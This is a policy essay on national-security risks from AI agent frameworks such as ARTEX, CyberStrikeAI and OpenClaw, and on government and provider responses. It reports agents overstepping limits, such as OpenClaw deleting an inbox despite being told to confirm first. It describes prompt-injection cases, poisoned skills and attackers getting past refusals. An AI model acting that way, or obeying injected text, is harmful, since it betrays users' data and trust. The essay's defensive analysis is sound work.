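It can be unclear whether an attack even used an agent. The University of Lugano disclosed that intruders had taken data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, said an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited a flaw in software for building forms. According to Netzwoche, the logs suggested automation because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time, but an ordinary script can do that too. Valnegri's main worry is identity theft, since someone could use the data to apply to banks, insurers or public offices in the victims' names.

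The Swiss NCSC also reported that the number of attack agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. It took this as a sign that the tools were spreading and predicted more successful attacks. The prediction is reasonable, but the number has the same weakness as the counts of ARTEX consoles. Schütz has been more measured than the notice, expecting faster and more intense attacks but no "apocalypse". His agency had seen no targeted attacks of this type on individuals' online banking.

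### When crime becomes a national security matter

Most cybercrime is a matter for the police, even when there is a lot of it, because a country can usually absorb many separate harms such as stolen customer lists. Cybercrime becomes a national security matter when it interrupts something the whole country depends on, overwhelms the people who respond to it, or serves a foreign state.

Criminals interrupted essential services before AI agents existed. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. A year later Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a criminal group disabled government systems. The Colonial attack caused a fuel shortage by hitting one well-placed company, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to the danger. But more attempts raise the chance that one reaches a pipeline,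 a hospital network or a supplier with thousands of customers, perhaps without the attacker intending it.

Scale matters most for response capacity. Suppose a country's incident responders can handle 20 serious cases at a time and each takes two weeks, so they can keep up with ten new cases a week. If AI agents raise new cases to 15 a week, the queue grows by five a week, and after two months 40 organisations are waiting for help. Each case may be no worse than before, but a hospital at the back of the queue waits for weeks. These numbers are invented. Real incident counts would be much more useful if governments also published how many incidents their teams can handle at the same time.

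Criminals can also help a state without working for it. An intelligence service could buy a ministry's stolen passwords from someone who collected them for fraud, and large-scale credential theft of the kind Google described gives the service more passwords to choose from.

The Swiss cases come close to these thresholds without clearly crossing them. Attackers got into a cantonal authority and an IT provider, and the provider could have given them access to its customers' systems. But they caused no major outage, and ten attacks would not overwhelm a national agency. Constantin's account of the first five cases and Netzwoche's report of the next count justify preparation but not emergency powers.

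### Terrorist groups

Terrorist groups want damage and publicity, so they can skip the slow final steps of turning a break-in into money, which limit criminals. An agent framework that gets a terrorist group into a water utility's systems may therefore be more dangerous than the same framework in a criminal gang's hands.

To cause physical damage, an attacker who gets in still has to understand the equipment and get past safety systems that work independently of the network. Claude Mythos Preview's success on the UK institute's simulated industrial control system suggests that leading models can do some of this work. The safeguards on such models hinder terrorist groups, but they will matter less if open-weight models reach the same level.

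Official assessments have mostly focused on other uses. In October 2023 the British government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* expected AI to help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and planning, but expected the need for physical supplies to almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. The forecast period has now ended, and the report was mainly about chatbots.

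Violent individuals have used chatbots since then. US prosecutors said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had researched explosives with an AI chat application. This is serious for model companies, but an agent framework would have added little because the remaining work was physical. The Yemeni rocket group gained more from agents, but it already had engineers and rockets. Unit 42, Google and the Swiss agency have not linked the intrusions they described to a terrorist group. This is limited reassurance, because Google named no group and the Swiss attackers remain unknown.

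### Biological misuse

The concern about biological weapons is mostly about models rather than frameworks. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concludes that general-purpose AI can provide expert-level laboratory guidance. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. According to the report, it is difficult to judge how much material obstacles, such as the need for equipment and hands-on skill, still hold people back.

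Adding safeguards was a sensible precaution when the companies could not rule out a very large harm, but it doesn't show that their models would enable a novice to obtain a weapon, or how much the models add to the risk. Answers to written questions are also an uncertain guide to laboratory success, because people fail in laboratories for reasons that no text covers.

Hong and colleagues measured that difference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the people with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones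 may help more.

An offensive framework such as ARTEX is irrelevant to biological work because its tools are for computer networks. A general-purpose framework could connect a model to biological design software and keep a long project organised, which might help a trained scientist more than a novice. It could also run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But an agent without access to an automated laboratory still needs a person to obtain the materials and do the experiments, and the trial suggests that novices find this hard even with a model's advice.

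## When governments and essential services run these frameworks themselves

A ministry or bank that installs an agent gives intruders something new to attack, because the agent holds passwords, reads messages from strangers and acts on what it reads. An open framework can therefore make a country less secure even if no attacker ever runs it, although the formula for added harm counts defenders' use of a framework as a benefit.

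The harm can happen in three ways. An outsider can hide instructions in something the agent reads. Staff can install a malicious add-on. Or the agent can send confidential data to a company abroad, where a foreign government may be able to demand it. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, has had all three problems, and governments have named it in their responses.

### OpenClaw's rise and its faults

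The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic asked for a new name, then OpenClaw at the end of January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and said the project would move to a foundation and stay open. Users run the program on their own computers and send it tasks through WhatsApp, Slack and similar apps. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday in March to have engineers install it on their laptops.

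OpenClaw started as a hobby project with few security controls. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in it, according to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). More than 100 were high-severity, and more than ten were critical, which means a remote attacker could easily use them to take over a system without logging in. The total partly reflects OpenClaw's popularity, since more people look for flaws in a famous program. Its maintainers had patched many of the vulnerabilities.

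The default settings are arguably a bigger problem, because OpenClaw can be up to date and still be unsafe. Unless the user turns on a sandbox, the agent can open every file that the user can, including stored passwords and keys. In a shared chat channel, it may also accept instructions from anyone present. On misconfigured servers that Jamieson O'Reilly found online, a stranger could read months of private messages and change what the owner saw, Krebs on Security reports. O'Reilly has since volunteered as the project's security adviser but still would not give an OpenClaw agent "unfettered access to my business".

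Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It started deleting Yue's inbox anyway, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

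A better model would prevent some of these mistakes, but probably not all. *Agents of Chaos*, an academic study of OpenClaw, argues that connecting even a strong model to tools and memory creates new kinds of failure.

### Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

A model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting an instruction in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. If the model follows it, the attacker can use the agent's tools and passwords without stealing them.

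The damage depends on what the agent can reach. The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads strangers' emails and confidential contracts already has the first two. Leaving out the tool for sending messages, as Unit 42 advised for the meeting assistant, therefore helps a lot, but only if the agent has no other way to send data out, such as a web browser.

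In January 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to spread OpenClaw. The makers of Cline, an AI programming assistant, used an agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could submit. The attacker submitted a report with a hidden instruction, then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed an OpenClaw agent with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A government department could therefore be running OpenClaw even if nobody there had chosen it.

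An agent with long-term memory gives attackers more time. IMDA describes how someone could plant several notes in the agent's memory that look harmless separately but combine into an instruction to copy financial data to an outside location. The notes remain after a restart, so the theft may happen weeks after the message that caused it.

Many governments want agents for cyber defence. Agents doing this work often have to read material that an attacker may have written. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted open-source program for security problems. Instructions planted in the program made the agents run harmful commands on the user's computer, despite the agents' existing protections.

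AI Now concludes that organisations should not use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It argues that the weakness comes from the way language models work, so a better version of the same design won't remove it. The Australian Signals Directorate is more permissive. It advises organisations to isolate agents used in cyber defence and to increase their autonomy only as confidence grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

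The disagreement is mostly about whether an agency can accept an agent that attackers sometimes take over. If the agent runs on a separate machine with no passwords or valuable data, a takeover may do very little harm. Isolation is therefore a good defense against the attack that AI Now demonstrated, but it does not protect the agent's conclusions. An attacker who controls an isolated agent could still make it report that a dangerous program is safe, and the agency might then install that program on its main network. AI Now warns against using such output in security decisions for this reason. A sensible compromise would be to let agents search for problems but never certify that a program has none.

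AI Now also doubts that human approval helps much, because people under time pressure start approving requests without reading them. This is a good argument against asking for approval at every step. It is weaker against Singapore's advice to require approval only for payments, deletions and other serious or irreversible actions, because a person who gets only a few requests a day can read them properly.

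### Poisoned add-ons

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are plain-language instructions, often with some program code, that tell the agent how to do a particular task. Users can download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone can submit one. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February, according to IMDA. Some were disguised as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed software that steals data from Apple computers.

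Infosecurity Magazine puts the marketplace at roughly 10,700 skills, so nearly 8% were malicious. The Slovak security company ESET (2026) later scanned a much larger collection from several popular repositories. Between March and May, the number of skills it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported the fivefold rise in malicious skills but not the fifteenfold rise in the number scanned.

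If an agency picked 20 skills at random, it would have about an 80% chance of installing at least one malicious skill at the ClawHub rate of 8%, but only about 6% at ESET's rate of 0.3%. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody picks skills at random and attackers try to make theirs attractive. O'Reilly showed how easy this is by inflating the popularity of a harmless demonstration skill that contained a back door, which many users then downloaded. A high download count is therefore a poor reason to trust a skill.

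ESET's "malicious" category also includes skills that help their user attack other people, with tools common in ransomware attacks. An agency choosing skills mainly needs to know how many would harm the agency itself, but ESET does not count these separately. ESET also flagged more than 25,000 skills as suspicious, but stresses that many of the behaviours it looks for have legitimate uses.

ESET also found a skill that could rewrite itself, so a reviewer who approved it as harmless could not be sure it would stay that way. Other skills claimed to be security scanners but used only basic methods. An agent may report their "not detected" results with great confidence, so an agency that relied on such a scanner could be worse off than one that knew it had none.

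Some attackers offer a fake copy of the whole program instead of a malicious add-on. Kaspersky identified more than 15,000 samples of malware posing as agent software in the first months of 2026, including fake versions of OpenClaw, according to Business Recorder's *Kaspersky detects over 92,000 malware attacks disguised as AI services* (2026). Employees who install an agent secretly are probably more likely to get a fake, because the IT department hasn't given them a safe copy.

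### Data passing to a foreign host

When OpenClaw uses an outside company's model, the user's messages, files and emails can reach that company without the user noticing. A Chinese ministry using Claude or GPT could send its data to an American company this way, and an American agency using a Chinese service would have the same problem.

On 15 February 2026, Moonshot, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, announced Kimi Claw, a version of OpenClaw that runs on Moonshot's computers with Moonshot's own models. *Kimi Claw*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the service's national security risks could exceed those of TikTok if many people adopt it. TikTok collects data from one app, whereas an always-on agent may have access to a person's files, email and accounts. IAPS is particularly concerned about a feature called "Bring Your Own Claw", which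 connects an agent on the user's own computer to Moonshot's systems and so puts at risk any data that agent can reach.

The legal argument is that China's National Intelligence Law gives the authorities broad powers to demand data from Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. Kimi's privacy policy names a company registered in Singapore as the provider and does not mention China. It also lets the provider share user data with related companies for "internal administration", which it does not define. IAPS reports no case of Moonshot giving user data to the Chinese government, so its memo is evidence only of an opportunity for spying. That is enough reason to keep official documents off the service, but a weak basis for accusing Moonshot of wrongdoing.

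IAPS also worries about dependence. Moonshot's model cost roughly one-eighth as much as a leading American one, and paying members got the agent hosting at no extra charge. People who have built their work around a cheap service may resist later attempts to restrict it.

The memo makes four recommendations to the US government. The Department of Commerce, its AI testing centre and the intelligence agencies should urgently examine where Kimi Claw's data goes. Federal agencies should warn the public about always-on agents, especially those hosted by companies under Chinese law. The government should support American-hosted alternatives that compete on price. It should also consider banning OpenClaw and Chinese AI services from federal devices and from contractors' devices used for federal work.

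The last recommendation combines two different problems. Banning OpenClaw, which is not Chinese, would mainly protect against hidden instructions, bad add-ons and unsafe settings, while banning Moonshot's services would mainly keep data out of China. Banning everything from the Chinese AI industry would also cover open-weight models that an agency can run on its own servers without sending any data to China.

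In June, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. Johnson (2026) reported in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the order became public only in October. Mullin's main reason was that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China. An agency can request an exception 60 days in advance if it has a "compelling justification", such as being unable to do an essential job otherwise. The order names no other Chinese AI company, so it does not cover Moonshot or Kimi Claw.

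### China's limits and subsidies

China restricted OpenClaw and promoted it in the same week. In early March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) attributes these details to unnamed people and says Reuters could not immediately verify them. But public statements were consistent with these reports. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* says the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw and the central bank warned about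 AI in finance.

*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) found that six local districts drafted subsidies for OpenClaw businesses within a single week. The largest offered up to 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) per recipient. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, planned free installation services and up to two million yuan for companies that contributed important code or built industrial skills, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) reported that the zone offered up to five million yuan, and that one-person companies could get up to three years of free office space.

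Futian, another Shenzhen district, went further and used the software for official work. It launched a modified version known as "Government Lobster", after OpenClaw's logo. The system reviews seven types of document for people changing their health permits and produces an opinion for officials within minutes, while a manual check could take a full working day. These figures come from China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), which relies on the district and on the chief scientist of the company that built the system. Neither source is neutral, and the article gives no error rate.

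The restrictions and the subsidies are less contradictory than they look. The notices were about staff installing OpenClaw on office devices, whereas Futian had a contractor adapt it and run it within the government's own security arrangements. Most of the subsidies were for private companies. Some tension remains, because the districts competing for start-ups gain from fast adoption, while the central government would have to deal with a breach at a state bank. Cheng notes that Beijing and Shanghai did not offer OpenClaw subsidies in this round.

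China then moved from notices to general rules. A standards committee consulted on security guidelines for "OpenClaw-type" agents from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*. On 8 May three national bodies jointly issued guidelines on AI agents that stressed safety and control, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026).

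### Singapore's advice and the Five Eyes guidance

Singapore advised caution with OpenClaw but did not ban it. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) acknowledges that such agents make people more productive. It advises individuals to keep the open-source version off devices that hold sensitive data. It advises organisations to keep it out of mission-critical environments and systems that handle sensitive data, and to use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with broad access.

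Singapore's advice is close in substance to China's position, since both governments want the unmodified program kept away from important systems. The main differences are that Singapore's advice is public, gives reasons and leaves the decision to each organisation. A hospital can use it to work out which tasks are safe, but could not do so with a notice that only tells staff not to install the program. The weakness of Singapore's approach is that a careless organisation can ignore the advice.

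The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain are stricter than Singapore in one respect, because their advice covers any agent, while Singapore's warning is about the open-source version of OpenClaw. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests that, before automating a repetitive task, organisations ask whether it could be simplified or dropped. Yet it acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations are probably using them for work that the agencies would consider too sensitive.

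### What an agency can choose

An agency has four main choices, which it can combine.

| Choice | What it protects against | Main cost | A typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | All three kinds of harm, where staff obey | Lost time savings and no experience with agents | Staff use agents on personal devices |
| Approved list | Known bad add-ons and unsafe versions | Repeated reviews, and slower security fixes | An approved add-on changes its behaviour |
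| Isolated use | Damage spreading beyond one machine | The agent cannot reach the data that would make it useful | The agent contacts an unexpected outside service |
| Domestic hosting | Foreign demands for stored data | Hardware or higher fees, and fewer models | One fault affects many offices at once |

A ban is the hardest option to enforce. Infosecurity Magazine cites a security company's finding that 22% of the organisations it monitored already had employees running OpenClaw without permission, though a single employee would be enough for a large organisation to count. The security experts the magazine interviewed all opposed a universal ban, although one thought a ban might suit highly regulated industries. Most of them work for companies that sell security products or services, and O'Reilly advises OpenClaw, so they have some interest in its continued use.

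Some Chinese bans covered personal phones on the employer's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). But an employee can switch to mobile data, or forward documents to a private account and use an agent at home. Asking staff to report existing installations was therefore a good idea, as long as those who did were not punished. If staff are punished for reporting, an agency will mostly learn about unapproved agents after something has gone wrong.

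Approved lists suit software that changes slowly, but OpenClaw changes often. Its maintainers released more than 100 updates between November and late April, or about four a week. An agency that took two weeks to approve each version would be about eight releases behind, and some of those releases would contain security fixes. The agency could approve urgent fixes faster, but it would then have less time to check them.

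Isolating an agent takes more work than putting it in a container, a common way of separating software from the rest of a computer. IMDA warns that an agent can sometimes escape from one. It recommends sending all the agent's outside connections through a checkpoint, and keeping the off switch and activity logs where the agent cannot change them. The incident with Yue's inbox shows why these controls should not depend on the agent following instructions. Isolation also makes an agent less useful, since a personal assistant can do little without seeing anyone's email or calendar. Staff may then gradually give it more access until it is barely isolated.

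Domestic hosting is already common in China, where ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu offer versions of OpenClaw that run on Chinese models and keep data in the country, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*. This solves the problem of a foreign host, but hidden instructions and malicious skills work just as well on a domestic server. Domestic hosting can also concentrate risk. China's internet regulator urges lower-level governments to use the same AI systems as their superiors, according to CSET's translation of the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. Small towns then don't have to evaluate models themselves, but a flaw in a shared system could expose every office that uses it.

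Most agencies are better off combining approaches than choosing one. They could keep agents away from classified files and control systems, allow experiments on isolated machines, and offer an approved domestic service for routine paperwork. The approved service probably reduces secret use more than a stricter ban would, because staff with a convenient tool have less reason to install their own.

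Failures can be hard to see under any of these arrangements. The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Because the agent is authorised to do both, the logs look normal and nobody notices for some time. Giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions would make such activity easier to spot.

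By default, OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, while anything an attacker has planted in the agent's memory survives. An employee who notices strange behaviour and restarts the computer, as most people would, therefore deletes the evidence but leaves the agent compromised. CSA advises organisations to store the logs elsewhere and to rebuild a compromised agent from a clean copy instead of restarting it. An IT department can do that for agents it knows about, but an employee with a secret installation has probably never moved the logs.

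## What code hosts, model companies and hosting firms can stop

An attacker with an open framework usually depends on several private companies. One hosts the code, another supplies the model, and a third rents out the server the framework runs on. Any of them can refuse service, but each sees only part of the attack. The code host sees a download, the model company sees requests for help, and the hosting firm sees a server making connections. Gardhouse and colleagues call this kind of fragmentation the "many hands" problem and argue that agents make it worse by widening the gaps between what each company knows.

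### The sale and withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

A framework's developer has the most control over it before publishing it and very little afterwards, as with CyberStrikeAI, which a developer in China released in late 2025. The framework connects a model to more than 100 security tools. In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, the security company Team Cymru assesses that the developer has some ties to the Chinese government.

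Signs of misuse appeared early in 2026. *CyberStrikeAI tool adopted by hackers for AI-powered attacks*, a BleepingComputer report reposted by Brownie2019, linked the framework to an attacker who had compromised more than 500 firewalls in five weeks, because a server used in that campaign had also run CyberStrikeAI. The attacker therefore probably had the framework, but may not have used it for those break-ins. In Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*, David Shipley called publishing such a tool irresponsible, but he also expected hasty laws to harm good-faith research.

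The Chinese security company ThreatBook announced on 30 September that it had bought CyberStrikeAI (ThreatBook, *News Releases*). It promised to keep the free version available and to add controls against misuse (Veloso, 2026, *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*). On 26 November, ThreatBook discontinued the free version with immediate effect because attackers around the world were using such tools, including its own. It removed the project from GitHub and warned users not to assume that any forks were safe.

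By then, many people had copies. The software directory dev.co listed 813 forks in July, and The Hacker News cites an archived page from 10 October with more than 1,300. The number was probably higher by the time of the withdrawal. Unlike Anthropic after the Claude Code leak, ThreatBook could not demand that people delete their forks, because CyberStrikeAI's open-source licence, Apache 2.0, is irrevocable. Some independent forks stayed online.

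The withdrawal's effect is unknown because nobody has published a count of CyberStrikeAI installations from before and after it. A week later, according to Waqas (2026), in *Microsoft Links Linux Attack at Internet Provider to CyberStrikeAI*, Microsoft linked the framework to an attack in which intruders were querying an internet provider's subscriber records within seven minutes of their first command. The attack may well have happened before the withdrawal, but an intruder who already had a copy could do the same today.

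The withdrawal's harm to lawful users is easier to see. ThreatBook had said in September that people were running CyberStrikeAI in more than 2,300 networks. Anyone who used it for authorised tests can now keep an old copy that gets no fixes, trust a stranger's fork that may contain a back door, or apply for the closed edition. ThreatBook offers that edition only to verified enterprises, so a student or a small clinic may not qualify. ThreatBook also benefits, because the withdrawal removed a free competitor to its paid product. The abuse was still real, and Kaspersky and others had documented it independently.

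The closed edition has a full audit trail and permission controls for each action an agent takes. ThreatBook could have added similar controls to the free version, as it had planned, but anyone can delete controls from open code, so they would mostly have restrained careful users.

### What GitHub will remove

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI both left GitHub because their owners removed them. GitHub's own rules would probably not have required it to act.

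Those rules came out of a dispute that began in March 2021, when GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers while criminals were exploiting the same flaws. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the decision looked self-interested. Vumetric's *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit Code When Used in Active Attacks* (2021) describes the widespread criticism that followed and the rule change it led to. Under the new rules, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security projects and assumes that their authors mean well.

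GitHub makes an exception in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when it may restrict a dual-use project to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses GitHub to deliver malicious code. It usually only requires people to sign in to see the project, and removes the project only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, owners can appeal, and GitHub does not try to purge every copy.

This exception doesn't fit agent frameworks well. An operator can download ARTEX once and then attack from a rented server, so GitHub delivers nothing to the victim. GitHub can see who publishes and forks a project, but not what people do with it afterwards.

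An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the same day the developer withdrew the original. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times as many stars as the original, according to The Hacker News. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's first notice, people were forking it about once every two minutes. Many were probably defenders or just curious. The most popular copy was on GitHub, like the original, so GitHub could have restricted it.

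GitHub could apply its sign-in requirement to any framework with well-documented, widespread abuse, even if the attacks do not pass through GitHub. Defenders could still get the code with little inconvenience, and investigators would have a partial record of who had looked at it. The benefit would be small, because attackers could open accounts under false names or use a copy on another site. Removing the framework entirely would harm defenders much more and would stop few attackers, since Cisco Talos lists several other frameworks that do similar work.

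### Safeguards, account bans and identity checks

Because a closed model runs on its maker's servers, the maker sees much more of an attack than GitHub does. The maker can refuse a single request, close an account or save evidence for the police. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted operations that included breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026).

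These safeguards do not keep every attacker out. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Attackers often present a harmful job as a lawful one, as the operators of the September 2025 campaign did when they claimed to be testing defences. A banned user can also open another account or switch to another company's model.

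The same safeguards can block lawful work. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the ARTEMIS study's test even though the university had agreed to it, while ARTEMIS ran without refusals. A company that relies on refusals alone may turn away an honest tester and still help an attacker whose framework gives the model better instructions.

Account bans have a similar problem, because few of the people who use a model for security work are attackers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 100,000 such customers are attackers. If monitoring flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, it flags 90 attackers and 999 others, so about 92% of the flagged accounts belong to lawful customers. Any company that bans accounts automatically faces this problem. Having a person review each case reduces the mistakes but takes time, during which an agent can keep working.

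Identity checks let a company treat known testers differently from strangers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies defenders' identities and gives them different levels of access to its models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI TAC Program Expands Defender Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026). This should mean that the models refuse fewer legitimate requests from people who pass the check. Independent researchers and staff at small organisations are the most likely to fail it.

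Verifying a user's identity also reveals little about their intentions. One of the students in the Changsha operation had interned at a security company, and commercial spyware companies are real businesses with genuine paperwork. Some attributes, such as nationality, are hard to check. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for everyone after the US government ordered it to block foreign users, because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, according to Particle.news' *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Rapidly Raise Cyber Risk*.

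### Project Glasswing and restricted release

A company can also release a model only to chosen partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the UK institute's 32-step attack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave partners access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reports that Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of the risk of misuse.

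Restricted release avoids the problem of judging individual requests because most attackers can't use the model. But it depends on the partners and their suppliers keeping the model secure. The same bulletin mentions reports that three people gained unauthorised access to Mythos. A public release would reach far more people, but a single spy with access could pose a greater threat than thousands of ordinary users.

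The restriction was also short, so Glasswing is best understood as a head start for defenders. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so even a permanent restriction might have kept this level of ability from attackers for only about that long.

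The value of a head start depends on how quickly people install the fixes. If a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used program, every organisation that updates it benefits, including those with no access to Mythos. But the update also helps attackers work out where the flaw was. The automated system that Google described in November turned software updates into attacks in this way. A hospital that takes three months to install updates could be less safe after a flaw is found and fixed than it was while nobody knew about it.

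Restricting access mainly hurts defenders outside the programme. A small software maker or a foreign government has to wait for a later release or hope that a partner examines the code it uses. Anthropic, a private company, also decides which organisations get the advantage. A government could reduce this problem by asking Anthropic to include water utilities, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain important open-source programs.

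### Why attackers' ARTEX servers mostly ran Chinese models

Safeguards on Claude and GPT matter less if attackers use other models. ARTEX supports both, but the FBI's first notice reports that Chinese models were the most common on servers that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The notice attributes this to a good balance of abilities, low cost, and no observable safeguards when the operator presents the work as penetration testing. It bases the finding on other organisations' reports and gives no percentages.

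The same pattern appears in a later account, *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), which summarises CrowdStrike's findings on VAPOR PANDA. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October. It mainly used DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In one intrusion, planning alone consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens. That would cost $140 at an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3 per million. Price alone could therefore lead an attacker with 200 targets to choose a cheap model.

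The finding may also reflect DeepSeek's general popularity. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens that OpenRouter counted in the week of 5 to 11 October, or about 24%, far more than any other model. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But DeepSeek would probably be common among attackers even if they chose their models the way everyone else does.

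Language and location are probably another reason operators choose Chinese models. Among the exposed ARTEX consoles where researchers could identify the language, 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English, according to The Hacker News. A console's language is only a rough guide to who runs it. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so many operators there would start with a Chinese model regardless of its safeguards.

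The FBI's finding is therefore weak evidence that safeguards drove attackers away from Claude and GPT. Better evidence would come from comparing the models used by English-speaking operators, or from seeing what ARTEX users did after DeepSeek tightened its safeguards. If safeguards do push attackers to other models, they still help as long as those models are less capable. An attacker whose model is several months behind will fail more often against a well-maintained network, though perhaps not against a neglected one.

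### What publishers of open-weight models can still do

DeepSeek cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded, but many attackers may be renting access instead of running their own copies, because renting is easier than buying the hardware for a large model. When they rent, DeepSeek or another host handles every request and could refuse it. The FBI does not say how many of the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, another host or a private copy.

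A publisher can do almost everything on its own service that a closed-model company can, including monitoring use and closing accounts. For example, DeepSeek could ask for proof of permission before its service helps with a penetration test. This would hinder the operators the FBI describes, at least until they moved to another model that ARTEX supports. It would also burden honest testers in the same way that similar rules at Anthropic or OpenAI do.

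A publisher's licence could also require commercial hosts to monitor for misuse. A legitimate hosting firm would have reason to comply because it has customers and contracts to protect, but a criminal with a private server would ignore the condition. Token volume alone would be a poor warning sign. The VAPOR PANDA intrusion used 1.4 billion tokens, which is a lot for one job but only about 0.003% of a week's traffic to V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter. The firm would have to inspect some customers' requests, and lawful customers may reasonably object to that.

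Safeguards inside the model are easier to remove. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the hosting company Prime Intellect tested a DeepSeek model modified to remove its refusals and found that its scores on two tests of ability had not changed. Training a model to refuse may still stop people who use it as published, but not anyone willing to look for a modified copy.

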